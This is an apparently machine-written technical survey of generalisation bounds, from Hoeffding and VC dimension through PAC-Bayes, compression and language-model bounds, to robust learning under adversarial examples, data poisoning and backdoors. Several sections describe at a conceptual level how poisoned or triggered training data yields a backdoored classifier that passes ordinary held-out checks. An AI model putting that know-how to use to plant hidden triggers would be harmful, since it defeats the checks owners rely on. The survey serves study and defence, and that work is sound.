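# Generalisation bounds under adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors

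## What a generalisation bound says, and which assumption each attack breaks

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. These bounds come from statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970 and by Leslie Valiant in 1984. The classical results apply when nobody is trying to mislead the learner. An attacker can do so by tampering with the training data, which is called poisoning. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. An attacker can also make small changes to the inputs of the finished model, or combine the two approaches by placing the same hidden pattern in the training data and in the test inputs. Each of these attacks breaks an assumption that the classical proofs rely on.

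### Two errors and the gap between them

The basic vocabulary comes from classification. A distribution D is a probability law over pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as an image and y is its correct label. A training sample S consists of n pairs drawn from D. A classifier f is a function from inputs to labels, and a learner is a procedure that takes S and returns a classifier, usually from a class H fixed beforehand (all neural networks of one given shape, say). The loss scores a single prediction. Here it is the zero–one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and averaging it in two ways gives two errors:

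- Population error: err_D(f) = P[f(x) ≠ y], for a pair (x, y) drawn from D.
- Empirical error: err_S(f) = the number of training examples that f gets wrong, divided by n.

The generalisation gap is the population error minus the empirical error. The learner can compute only the empirical error, because D is unknown.

A classifier might learn to sort photographs into ten classes from 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class. The training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in many of this field's experiments, has this size and balance. If the classifier gets 1,000 of its training images wrong, its empirical error is 2%. Its owner wants to know its error on new photographs from the same source.

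A classifier's empirical error can be far from its population error. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a classifier that returns the recorded label for any input in the sample and 0 for every other input. Its empirical error is zero, but if half of all inputs have the label 1, and inputs vary continuously so that none ever recurs exactly, its population error is one half.

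### A bound for a million classifiers

Start with one classifier, fixed before anyone draws the sample. Each training example is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with probability err_D(f), and the empirical error is the average of n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that this average strays from its mean by more than ε:

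P[ |err_S(f) − err_D(f)| > ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, ε comes to about 1.4 percentage points.

But the coin-toss argument does not cover a learner that looks at S and then picks a classifier that does well on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) attributes the difficulty to using the same sample both to fit the model and to estimate its error. The usual remedy is to require that the two errors be close for every classifier in H at once, a property called uniform convergence. The guarantee then covers whichever classifier the learner picks.

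For a finite class this takes one more step, the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. There is one bad event per classifier, so

P[ some f in H has |err_S(f) − err_D(f)| > ε ] ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nε²)

where |H| is the number of classifiers in the class. Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the probability of failure that one is willing to accept, and solve for ε:

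ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) )

For one million classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000,000), about 17.5. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000875, whose square root is 0.0296. With 95% confidence, all million classifiers have a gap of at most about 3 percentage points, so one with 2% empirical error has a population error of at most 5%. Searching a million classifiers instead of testing a single one only about doubles the margin, because the size of the class enters through its logarithm. With the 50,000 images of the running example, the margin shrinks to 1.3 points.

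Uniform convergence also shows how the learner's choice compares with the best one available. Let f̂ be the classifier with the lowest empirical error and f* the one with the lowest population error. Then

err_D(f̂) ≤ err_S(f̂) + ε ≤ err_S(f*) + ε ≤ err_D(f*) + 2ε

so the excess error of f̂ over the best classifier in H is at most 2ε, or 6 points in the worked case. This argument never supposes that any classifier in H is good. Learning theorists call that setting agnostic. In the realizable setting some classifier in H makes no mistakes at all, and the bound is much sharper. A classifier whose population error exceeds ε gets through n examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−εn). Summing over the class limits the population error of any classifier with a perfect training record to ln(|H|/δ)/n. For the same million classifiers and 10,000 examples that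 is 0.17%.

A bound can be correct but vacuous. Suppose the image classifier is a network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits. The class has at most 2 to the power 32,000,000 members, so it is finite and the agnostic formula applies. On 50,000 images, the formula gives a gap of roughly 15, or 1,500%, which is useless because no error can exceed 100%. Much of the later theory, including Rademacher complexity and algorithmic stability, is an attempt to base bounds on something better than the number of classifiers.

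### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Counting classifiers gives no useful bound when H is infinite, even if each classifier is very simple. For example, a threshold classifier on a line gives the label 1 to every number below a cut-off a and 0 to the rest, and there are infinitely many possible cut-offs. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis and written d, is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never give 0 to the left of two points and 1 to the right. Intervals, which give the label 1 inside a segment and 0 outside it, have d = 2, because they can label two points in every way but can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

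In both cases d equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this isn't true in general. Zhao's counterexample is the class of classifiers that output the sign of sin(ax). They have only one parameter, a, but a wave that oscillates fast enough can match any labels on any number of suitably chosen points, so d is infinite.

A finite d helps because a classifier's error on a sample depends only on the labels it gives to the sample's points. Cut-offs between the same two neighbouring points give the same labels, so thresholds produce only n + 1 different labellings of n points. In general, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of labellings of n points to at most (en/d)^d once n exceeds d. This bound grows polynomially in n, whereas there are 2ⁿ possible labellings. The proof of uniform convergence compares S with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, so only the labels on those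 2n points matter. A union bound over labellings can then replace the union bound over classifiers. The resulting bound on the gap is of order √((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the full result the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. For two labels and zero–one loss, a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any learner and any sample size, there is a distribution on which the learner fails. Problems with more than two labels need an extended version of the VC dimension.

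### Where an attacker can get in

The derivation assumes that the training examples are independent draws from a single distribution D and that test inputs come from the same D. It assumes nothing about the shape of D. Hoeffding's inequality needs the independence, and each toss has mean err_D(f) only if its example came from D. If test inputs come from a different distribution, the bound on err_D(f) still holds, but err_D(f) is no longer the error the user sees. To get around the guarantee, an attacker must break at least one of these assumptions.

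**Clean learning** keeps both, and the error in question is the population error err_D(f).

**Adversarial examples** break the assumption about test inputs. The training images are intact, but the attacker may alter each test image by a small amount, for instance by moving every pixel value by at most r. The relevant quantity is the robust error at radius r:

P[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within distance r of x ]

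The finite-class argument still holds because the training sample is still clean. Whether f is wrong somewhere within r of a given image is again a coin toss with a fixed probability, and the million classifiers again have a gap of 3 points, now between robust error on the sample and robust error on the population. For infinite classes, however, the VC dimension of H no longer controls how many patterns of robust mistakes are possible. Empirical robust error is also hard to measure, because computing it requires finding the worst change to each training image. A search that finds no change that causes a mistake may have missed one, as Zhao warns, so the error put into the bound may be too low.

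**Poisoning** breaks the assumption about the training data. The attacker changes up to a fraction η of the sample, the poisoning budget, before the learner receives it. With η = 1% that is 500 of the 50,000 images. The learner holds an altered sample S′ and returns a classifier f_S′, while test inputs remain ordinary draws from D. The error of interest is

the largest err_D(f_S′) over all S′ that differ from S in at most ηn examples

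The attacker can choose which examples to alter, and how, after inspecting all the others, so the altered examples are neither independent nor drawn from D. Still, 500 changes can shift the empirical error of any one classifier by at most one percentage point, which gives some protection to the average error over all inputs. This limit doesn't protect a single photograph x₀ that the attacker has picked in advance. In that case, the error to study is the probability, over the draw of the clean sample, that the attacker can make f_S′ mislabel x₀.

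**Backdoors** break both assumptions, and a single pattern links the two breaches. The attacker plants a trigger t(x), such as a small patch or a faint overlay, in some training images and later adds it to test images in order to obtain a chosen label ℓ. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, measure the outcome by two errors:

- Clean error: P[f(x) ≠ y].
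- Trigger error: P[f(x + t(x)) ≠ ℓ].

The attacker wants both to be small. In this setting, the attacker adds the trigger only to a fraction α of the images already labelled ℓ. If ℓ is "truck" and α is 10%, the attacker alters 500 of the 5,000 truck images, so the poisoning budget η is 1% of the whole training set. Papers can give poison rates that differ tenfold for the same attack, depending on which of the two fractions they report.

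A backdoor differs from poisoning and adversarial examples carried out side by side because its changes to the training data and the test inputs are linked. An adversarial change exploits weaknesses left by ordinary training, whereas a trigger can be a pattern that would have had no effect on the same network trained on clean images.

The owner can check the model on new data, say 10,000 trustworthy photographs that played no part in training. Because the classifier is fixed before the check, the one-classifier version of Hoeffding's inequality applies, and the measured error is within 1.4 points of err_D(f), whatever happened to the training set. This exposes an attack on overall accuracy, and NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches such attacks. But the check doesn't measure the robust error, the trigger error or how the classifier labels x₀, and a successful backdoor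 is designed to pass it.

### Kinds of poisoning

"Poisoning" covers attacks with different aims, and a bound for one kind may not apply to another. The table follows NIST's distinctions, though NIST calls indiscriminate attacks "availability" poisoning.

| Kind | What the attacker wants | What the attacker alters | In the image example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | More mistakes on ordinary inputs generally | Training images, labels or both | 500 images get wrong labels and accuracy drops |
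| Instance-targeted | A mistake on one test input known in advance | Training images, labels or both | One particular photograph of a ship comes out as "truck" |
| Clean-label | Any of the aims in this table | Training images only; every label stays correct | 500 truck images carry faint noise and keep the label "truck" |
| Backdoor | A chosen label whenever the trigger is present | Training images, sometimes labels, and the test image | Any photograph with a small patch in the corner comes out as "truck" |

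The clean-label row overlaps with the other three because it restricts the attacker's method but not the aim. The restriction is realistic when someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. For example, attackers can submit program files to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus software labels them. BadNets, the first backdoor attack, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017, put a patch on some training images and relabelled them as the target class. Clean-label backdoors came later and, according to NIST, typically need more poisoned examples to work.

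### Whose guarantee it is

An upper bound on the population error or the robust error helps the defender, but an upper bound on the trigger error helps the attacker. If the trigger error is at most 5%, at least 95% of triggered images receive the attacker's label. Yu and colleagues prove one bound on the clean error and another, under conditions on the trigger, on the trigger error. The attacker benefits from both, because a model with poor clean accuracy would never be deployed. A defender worried about backdoors instead needs a lower bound on the trigger error or a limit on how many predictions the trigger can change.

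Lower bounds on error need the same care. If a theorem shows that every learner has at least a certain population error once a fraction η of its data is bad, it guarantees the attacker that much error, even though defenders try to minimise the same quantity.

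## Bounds for learning from clean data

With clean data, VC theory shows that the best learner's population error is of order d/n in the realizable setting, and its excess error is of order √(d/n) in the agnostic setting. These rates ignore constant factors and a small term for δ, and no learner can beat them on every distribution. For example, the class of two-label classifiers that separate CIFAR-10 images (3,072 numbers each) with a flat boundary has d = 3,073. With 50,000 images, d/n is 6% and √(d/n) is 25%. Halving the realizable figure takes 100,000 images, while halving the agnostic one takes 200,000.

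Deep networks usually have far more weights than training examples, and their VC dimension d is typically at least of the order of the number of weights. ResNet-18, an image network used in many experiments, has 11.7 million weights. Even if d were no larger than that, √(d/n) would be about 15, or 1,500%, on 50,000 images. The bound is vacuous because, once d exceeds n, the class can label some set of n inputs in every possible way, so fitting the training data perfectly does not by itself guarantee anything about new data.

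### Random signs and the size of the weights

Rademacher complexity replaces the worst possible set of points with the data at hand. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, attach a fair random sign σᵢ to each training input, and see how closely the best classifier in H can match the signs:

R(H) = E[ max over f in H of | (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) | ]

A single fixed classifier scores about 1/√n, and a class that can match any signs scores 1. In the form that von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use for the zero–one loss, every f in H satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

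err_D(f) ≤ err_S(f) + R(H) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

For 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the last term is 1.2 percentage points, so the bound on the gap depends almost entirely on R(H). The proof reuses the imaginary second sample from the VC argument. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples leaves the probabilities unchanged but flips the sign of one term in the difference between the two errors. The proof can therefore give each term a random sign, and the gap can't exceed how well the class can fit these signs.

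This approach can avoid counting weights. Suppose a linear classifier scores inputs by w·x, where w has length at most B and x has length at most X. The signed sum Σ σᵢ(w·xᵢ) is at most B times the length of Σ σᵢxᵢ. Because random signs largely cancel, that vector has average length at most X√n, so the complexity is at most BX/√n whatever the number of weights. To cover labels as well as scores, the bound also counts a training example as an error if the classifier gets it right by less than a margin m, and the complexity term becomes BX/(m√n). Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky extended the idea to deep networks in 2017. Their bound replaces B with the product of the layers' norms, which measure how far each layer can stretch its input.

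In practice that product is enormous. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed a recent norm-based bound for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and got 3.8 × 10²¹ %, although the network's test error was 5.8%. They attribute this to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which pushes the norms up. Norms also don't rank networks reliably. Von Berg and colleagues cite a comparison of more than forty complexity measures in which many of the norm-based ones correlated negatively with generalisation.

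### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) tested whether standard networks can fit random signs. They replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained with the usual settings. The networks reached zero training error, and training took only slightly longer than usual. Test error was about 90%, which is chance level for ten classes. The networks also fitted images of random noise.

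One of these architectures, trained on the true labels without regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting), misclassified about 14% of test images. Adding two such techniques, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, reduced the error to 11%. So regularisation helped, but it can't be the main reason the network generalised.

The result makes the bound above useless, because a class that fits random labels on the sample has R(H) close to 1, and the bound then limits the error only to about 100%. The same networks can generalise well or not at all depending on the labels, so a useful measure has to depend on more than the architecture.

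### Can uniform convergence explain deep networks?

One remedy is to restrict H to the networks that training produces on typical samples. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that even this can fail. In their simplest example, each input has a small informative part and thousands of coordinates of random noise. Gradient descent produces a linear classifier whose weights combine the informative direction with the noise of the training examples. The noise in a new input is nearly unrelated to the memorised noise, so the informative part determines the prediction and the test error is small.

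Reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training sample gives a new sample that is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. The classifier gets every reversed example wrong, because the noise it memorised now points the wrong way and outweighs the informative part. A uniform bound has to cover this case, since both the classifier and the reversed sample are typical, and the classifier's test error differs from its error on the reversed sample by nearly 100%. The bound is therefore vacuous, even though it covers only classifiers that the algorithm produces. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a wide two-layer network trained to separate two concentric spheres. They also found that several norm-based bounds, measured on real networks, could grow as the training set grew.

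Researchers who replied to Nagarajan and Kolter's paper accepted the example but not the broader conclusion. In the reversed sample, the empirical error is far above the population error, which is the opposite of overfitting. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, proposed requiring uniform convergence only among predictors with zero error on the sample. This excludes the pairing of the trained classifier with the reversed sample. In a linear regression problem where ordinary uniform convergence fails, they showed that the restricted version explains why learning succeeds. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, bounded the trained classifier's error by relating it to a surrogate from a class with uniform convergence. They did this for an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's.

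These replies show that uniform convergence can still work as a proof technique, but they rely on simplified models and don't give a useful numerical bound for a ResNet. Von Berg and colleagues give a uniform bound that shrinks as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary grows, but they leave open whether it avoids the problem.

### Stability of the training procedure

Algorithmic stability gives bounds that depend on the learner rather than the hypothesis class. A learner has uniform stability γ if replacing any one training example changes the resulting model's loss on any input by at most γ. The expected generalisation gap is then at most γ. This is because replacing a training example with a fresh draw from D changes the model's loss on the old example by at most γ, and the old example is now independent of the training set, so the expected loss on it equals the expected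 loss on a new example. Averaging over all n positions gives the result.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied this to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights step by step, each time using the gradient of the loss on one randomly chosen example. Run SGD twice with the same random choices, on two samples that differ in a single example. Each step picks the differing example with probability 1/n. Otherwise both runs make the same kind of update, and if the loss is convex and smooth and the step size s is small enough, the update can't drive the two sets of weights further apart. When a step does pick the differing example, the distance grows by at most 2sL, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2sLT/n, and multiplying by L gives

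γ ≤ 2sL²T/n

With L = 1, a step size of 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the gap is at most 0.02 after one pass through the data. After fifty passes the bound rises to 1, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1.

The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so ordinary updates can also move the two runs further apart. Hardt and colleagues limited this by making the step size at step t proportional to 1/t. The bound then grows more slowly than the number of steps T. However, it depends on constants that are hard to bound for a real network, and practitioners rarely reduce the step size that quickly.

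Random labels are also a problem for uniform stability, which has to hold for every data set. The networks of Zhang and colleagues had a generalisation gap of about 90% on random labels, so any valid γ for the same training procedure, run for as many steps, is at least about 0.9 under zero–one loss.

### PAC-Bayes and compression

PAC-Bayes theory takes account of where training ended up. It bounds the average error of a random classifier drawn from a distribution Q, for instance a trained network with random noise added to its weights. Before seeing the sample, the analyst fixes a prior distribution Q₀ over classifiers. After training, the bound charges for the distance from Q₀ to Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

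average err_D ≤ average err_S + √( (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

where the averages run over classifiers drawn from Q, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖Q₀) is the average of ln(Q(f)/Q₀(f)) over the same draws. Because Q₀ doesn't depend on the sample, Hoeffding-type arguments control the gap on average over Q₀, and moving the average from Q₀ to Q costs KL. If Q₀ spreads its weight evenly over a finite class and Q picks one member, KL is ln|H|, and the finite-class bound returns almost unchanged.

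Large networks still tend to end up far from any prior chosen in advance. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a standard PAC-Bayes bound on weights for networks trained on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The bound passes 100% at around 100,000 weights and reaches 947% for a network with 4.2 million weights whose test error is 0.8%.

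Compression bounds choose the prior by description length. Fix a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and give each classifier with a c-bit codeword a share 2⁻ᶜ of the failure probability δ. For such codes the shares add up to at most 1, so a weighted union bound gives

err_D(f) ≤ err_S(f) + √( (c ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

With 50,000 images, the bound guarantees a gap below 10 points at 95% confidence only if the classifier fits into about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. ResNet-18 stored at 32 bits per weight takes about 47 million bytes. To come close to the required size, researchers start from random weights that a short seed can reproduce, train along only a few directions in weight space, and then round the result coarsely. The bound covers the compressed network, which may be less accurate than the original.

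### Bounds below 100% for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) produced the first non-vacuous bound for a network with many more weights than examples. They started from weights found by SGD on a two-class version of MNIST, added random noise, and adjusted the noise to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) improved on this approach, while Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Lotfi and colleagues (2022) based their bounds on compressing the network.

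Two papers from 2026 bound the error of the ordinary trained network instead. Bazinet and colleagues bound it by the error of a simpler surrogate plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Measuring this disagreement requires new images but no labels. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its surrogate from the network's last hidden layer, giving each input the majority label of its nearest training examples there. The table's figures for earlier work come from that paper's comparison.

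| Work | Network and data | What the bound covers | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Small network, MNIST | Network with noisy weights | about 2.5% | about 17% |
| Zhou and colleagues | LeNet-5, MNIST | Compressed network | about 1% | about 46% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Small network, MNIST | Network with noisy weights | about 1.4% | about 2.3% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | LeNet-5, MNIST | Compressed network | about 1% | 11.6% |
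| Lotfi and colleagues | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Compressed network | not listed | about 58% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Unaltered network | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Unaltered network | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Unaltered network | 19.4% | 44.6% |

The newest figures rely on data held out from training, so they are less of a theoretical advance than they seem. Bazinet and colleagues got the 17.4% bound by training a surrogate on a random part of the data and scoring it on the rest, much like an ordinary test. Their bound was 35% with a compressed surrogate and 28% with a PAC-Bayes surrogate.

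Göring and colleagues split the training set into five parts and trained additional networks, each with one part left out. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour surrogate got 5.7% of the held-out images wrong and disagreed with its own network on 1.8%. That network disagreed with the one trained on all the data on 1.2% of the 10,000 standard test images. With an allowance for sampling error in each, these three figures add up to a 12.4% bound on the error of the network trained on all the data. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the labelled test images would give a bound of 5.7%. The three-part bound does help to show where errors arise, and Göring and colleagues place their proof in the hold-out tradition.

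PAC-Bayes bounds with data-dependent priors work much like ordinary testing on held-out data. According to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), learning the prior from part of the data on a task like CIFAR-10 amounts to a more complicated train/test split.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports error bounds below 100% for 30 unaltered networks trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million images. One network with a validation error of 20% gets a bound of 30%. The method divides the input space into cells, and the computable version of the theorem adds to the training error only terms that depend on how the data fall into those cells. These bounds need caution because the theorem, as stated, would give the same small gap between training error and bound for a classifier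 that merely memorises its sample, which can't be right. When Bazinet and colleagues computed a bound of this kind on held-out data for CIFAR-10, they got 91%, slightly worse than the error of random guessing.

### Language models

Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 11 nats, so a bound above 11 is vacuous.

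Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the first bounds for language models treated whole documents as the independent examples. That left far fewer examples than parameters and, as Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, recount, required more than hundredfold compression, which crippled the models. Finzi and colleagues work with tokens instead. For a model with N parameters rounded to b bits each, trained on D tokens from a vocabulary of V, the complexity per token is essentially C = (N/D) b ln 2. Their bound is

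training loss + C ln V + v√C + √(2C) + cost of rounding

where v measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and √(2C) pays for mixing in a little random guessing so that no single loss can be unlimited. With 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits, C is about 1/9. The four added terms come to roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 nats in all. On top of a training loss of about 2, the bound is 3.8. In terms of uncertainty, this is like an even choice among 45 tokens, when the training loss corresponds to 7.

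The bound is far from vacuous, but it applies to a rounded and slightly smoothed version of the model. It also limits the loss only on newly sampled next tokens that follow contexts from the training data, which is a weaker guarantee than one for new documents. Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models, at 4 bits per parameter, and it improved as the models grew. They left out the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, because rounding did not work properly on it.

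*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the code by describing the training process instead of the weights. A student model generates candidate training text, and a teacher model trained on real data selects which candidates the student learns from. Anyone who knows the student's starting point and random seed can rebuild the trained student from the list of selections. Each selection takes few bits when the two models already make similar predictions, and the total comes to around one bit per parameter. Using one bit per parameter instead of three in the worked example would cut the margin from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats.

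Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for models with billions of parameters, better even than those 4-bit rounding would give if it lost no accuracy. The guarantee applies to the student, so a model trained in the ordinary way would first have to be distilled into one. The bound holds as long as the code exists, even if producing it would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

### What a bound under attack inherits

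Robust error is never smaller than clean population error, so any upper bound on robust error is also an upper bound on clean error. The same holds for a bound on the worst error under poisoning, because the attacker may change nothing. A useful upper bound of either kind would therefore also be a useful bound on clean error, and few such bounds exist for large networks.

Many proofs for attacked learners adapt a bound for clean data. Adversarial Rademacher complexity, for instance, applies the random-sign argument to the worst-case loss, and stability arguments are used for both adversarial training and poisoning. If the clean term is vacuous, it is much larger than whatever the attack adds. ResNet-18's VC term is about 1,500 percentage points, while a 1% poisoning budget can shift a fixed classifier's training error by only one point.

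The tighter bounds for image classifiers need held-out examples to learn a prior, score a surrogate or measure disagreement. Their proofs assume that these examples are independent draws from D, so they no longer apply if the attacker can alter the held-out examples as well as the training data.

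## How many examples robust learning needs

Ordinary learning needs on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension, to reach a population error of ε in the realizable setting, and d/ε² to reach an excess error of ε in the agnostic setting. Robust learning looks harder, because the classifier has to be right on every allowed change of an input as well as on the input itself. Until recently, the best general bound on its sample size could grow exponentially with d. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that in the worst case robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Montasser's proof, published in August, covers the realizable setting, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's, published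 in September, covers both. Both learners take a vote among many robustly trained classifiers, because a single one can fail however much data it gets.

### Robust empirical risk minimisation

A perturbation map U assigns to each input x the set U(x) of inputs that the attacker may put in its place. The robust loss of a classifier f on an example (x, y) is 1 if f(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise. The robust error, written rob_D(f), is the average robust loss over the distribution D. The robust error at radius r is the case where U(x) consists of the inputs within distance r of x. The theorems below allow any map, including maps not based on distance.

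Robust empirical risk minimisation, or RERM, returns the classifier in H that makes the fewest robust mistakes on the training sample. Adversarial training approximates it by searching for a harmful change to each training image and training on the changed image. "Realizable" now means that some classifier in H has zero robust error. In the agnostic setting, the benchmark is the lowest robust error in H. A class is robustly PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if some learner achieves robust error within ε of that benchmark with probability 1 − δ, from a number of examples that doesn't depend on D.

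### A class of VC dimension one that defeats every proper learner

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, built a very simple class on which RERM and every other proper learner fail. The construction starts with 3n inputs, all with the correct label +1, spaced so far apart that their perturbation sets don't overlap. For every way of picking n of these inputs, the class contains one classifier, which returns −1 at one point inside the perturbation set of each picked input and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers share any of the points where they return −1, and none of these points is one of the 3n original inputs. So every classifier is right on all the unaltered inputs, but an attacker can fool it at n of them.

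This class has VC dimension one. To label two points in every possible way, it would need one classifier that returns −1 on both and another that returns −1 on only the first. Two classifiers would then return −1 on the first point, which the construction rules out. However, for any n of the inputs and any subset of those n, some classifier is robustly wrong on exactly that subset.

Now let D be uniform over 2n of the 3n inputs, picked at random and unknown to the learner. The classifier whose weak spots lie near the n inputs that D leaves out has a robust error of zero. A proper learner with n training examples sees at most n of the inputs and must return a classifier with n weak spots. It does best to put them all near inputs it hasn't seen. Even if it has seen n different inputs, half of the remaining 2n belong to D, so about n/2 of the weak spots lie near inputs in D. That is a quarter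 of D's inputs, so the expected robust error is at least 25%. With n = 50,000, this bound holds for any proper learner with 50,000 training examples, although every classifier in the class has a clean error of zero.

Montasser and colleagues then combined such classes for all values of n into a single class. This class still has VC dimension one, but no number of examples is enough for a proper learner to learn it robustly.

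An improper learner can easily avoid this problem by taking a majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class for a given n. Each point is exceptional for at most one of the three, so the vote, unlike any classifier in the class, is +1 everywhere and has a robust error of zero.

The construction needs perturbation sets with very many members. If U(x) never has more than k members, RERM does learn, from about (d log k)/ε examples, a result that Montasser credits to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. Stored images satisfy this condition. If the attacker may move each of the 3,072 whole numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 levels, each number has 17 options, so k is 17 to the power 3,072 and its natural logarithm is about 8,700. Montasser and colleagues found that for some classes a proper learner such as RERM can't avoid a factor of log k, so it may need thousands of times more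 data than an improper learner. They left open whether this happens for any class of neural networks used in practice.

### The 2019 learner and its cost

Montasser and colleagues also proved that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable by an improper learner. Their method first runs RERM on every subset of the training examples whose size is a certain multiple of d, which gives a list of roughly n^d classifiers. It then replaces the training set with all allowed changes of its examples, and merges any two altered inputs that have the same correct label and that each classifier on the list labels alike, leaving a finite set. A boosting algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the points that earlier classifiers got wrong, picks classifiers from the list until their majority vote is right on every altered input. A final step reduces the number of classifiers in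 the vote.

The number of voters left depends on the dual VC dimension d\*, which is defined like the VC dimension d but with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. Each input splits a set of classifiers into those that give it one label and those that give it the other, and d\* is the size of the largest set that inputs can split in every possible way. For linear classifiers d\* is about the same as d, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.

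The guarantee comes from a compression argument. Order d\* voters remain, each trained on order d examples, so k training examples determine the whole vote, where k is of order d × d\*. The other n − k examples then serve as a test set. A union bound over the nᵏ possible choices of the k examples gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

rob_D(f) ≤ (k ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k)

Suppose d = 10, there are 60,000 examples, and the hidden constant in k is 1. If d\* is also 10, then k = 100 and the bound is 1.8%. In the worst case, d\* is 2,047, k is 20,470, and the bound is 570%. The learner is also computationally infeasible, since it needs n^d runs of RERM, or about 6 × 10⁴⁷.

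### Binomial bagging

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same learner on many random resamples of the data and lets the results vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a variant that they call binomial bagging:

1. For every subset A of the n training examples, run RERM on A to get a classifier h_A.
2. For an input x, compute the score b(x), the share of the 2ⁿ classifiers that give x the label 1.
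3. Return the label 1 if b(x) is at least one half, and 0 otherwise.

Drawing a subset at random is the same as tossing a fair coin for each example to decide whether to keep it. The number of examples kept follows a binomial distribution, hence the name.

The main theorem covers this learner and a version for the agnostic setting. Write rob\* for the lowest robust error in H. For every class of VC dimension d, every perturbation map and every distribution, the learner's output f satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

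rob_D(f) ≤ rob\* + C · [ √( rob\* (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

where C is a universal constant. In the realizable setting rob\* is zero, the square root disappears, and (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, up to a constant. In general (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² are enough. No learner can improve on these rates for all maps at once. One possible map is U(x) = {x}, which allows no change at all and turns the problem back into ordinary learning, where matching lower bounds have long been known.

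### Why the vote fails on at most 60d examples

To prove the realizable case, we fix a sample of n examples on which some classifier in H makes no robust mistakes. For each example i, we run binomial bagging on the other n − 1 and test the vote on every allowed change of xᵢ. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q, the number of examples on which the vote fails, is at most 60d, however large n is.

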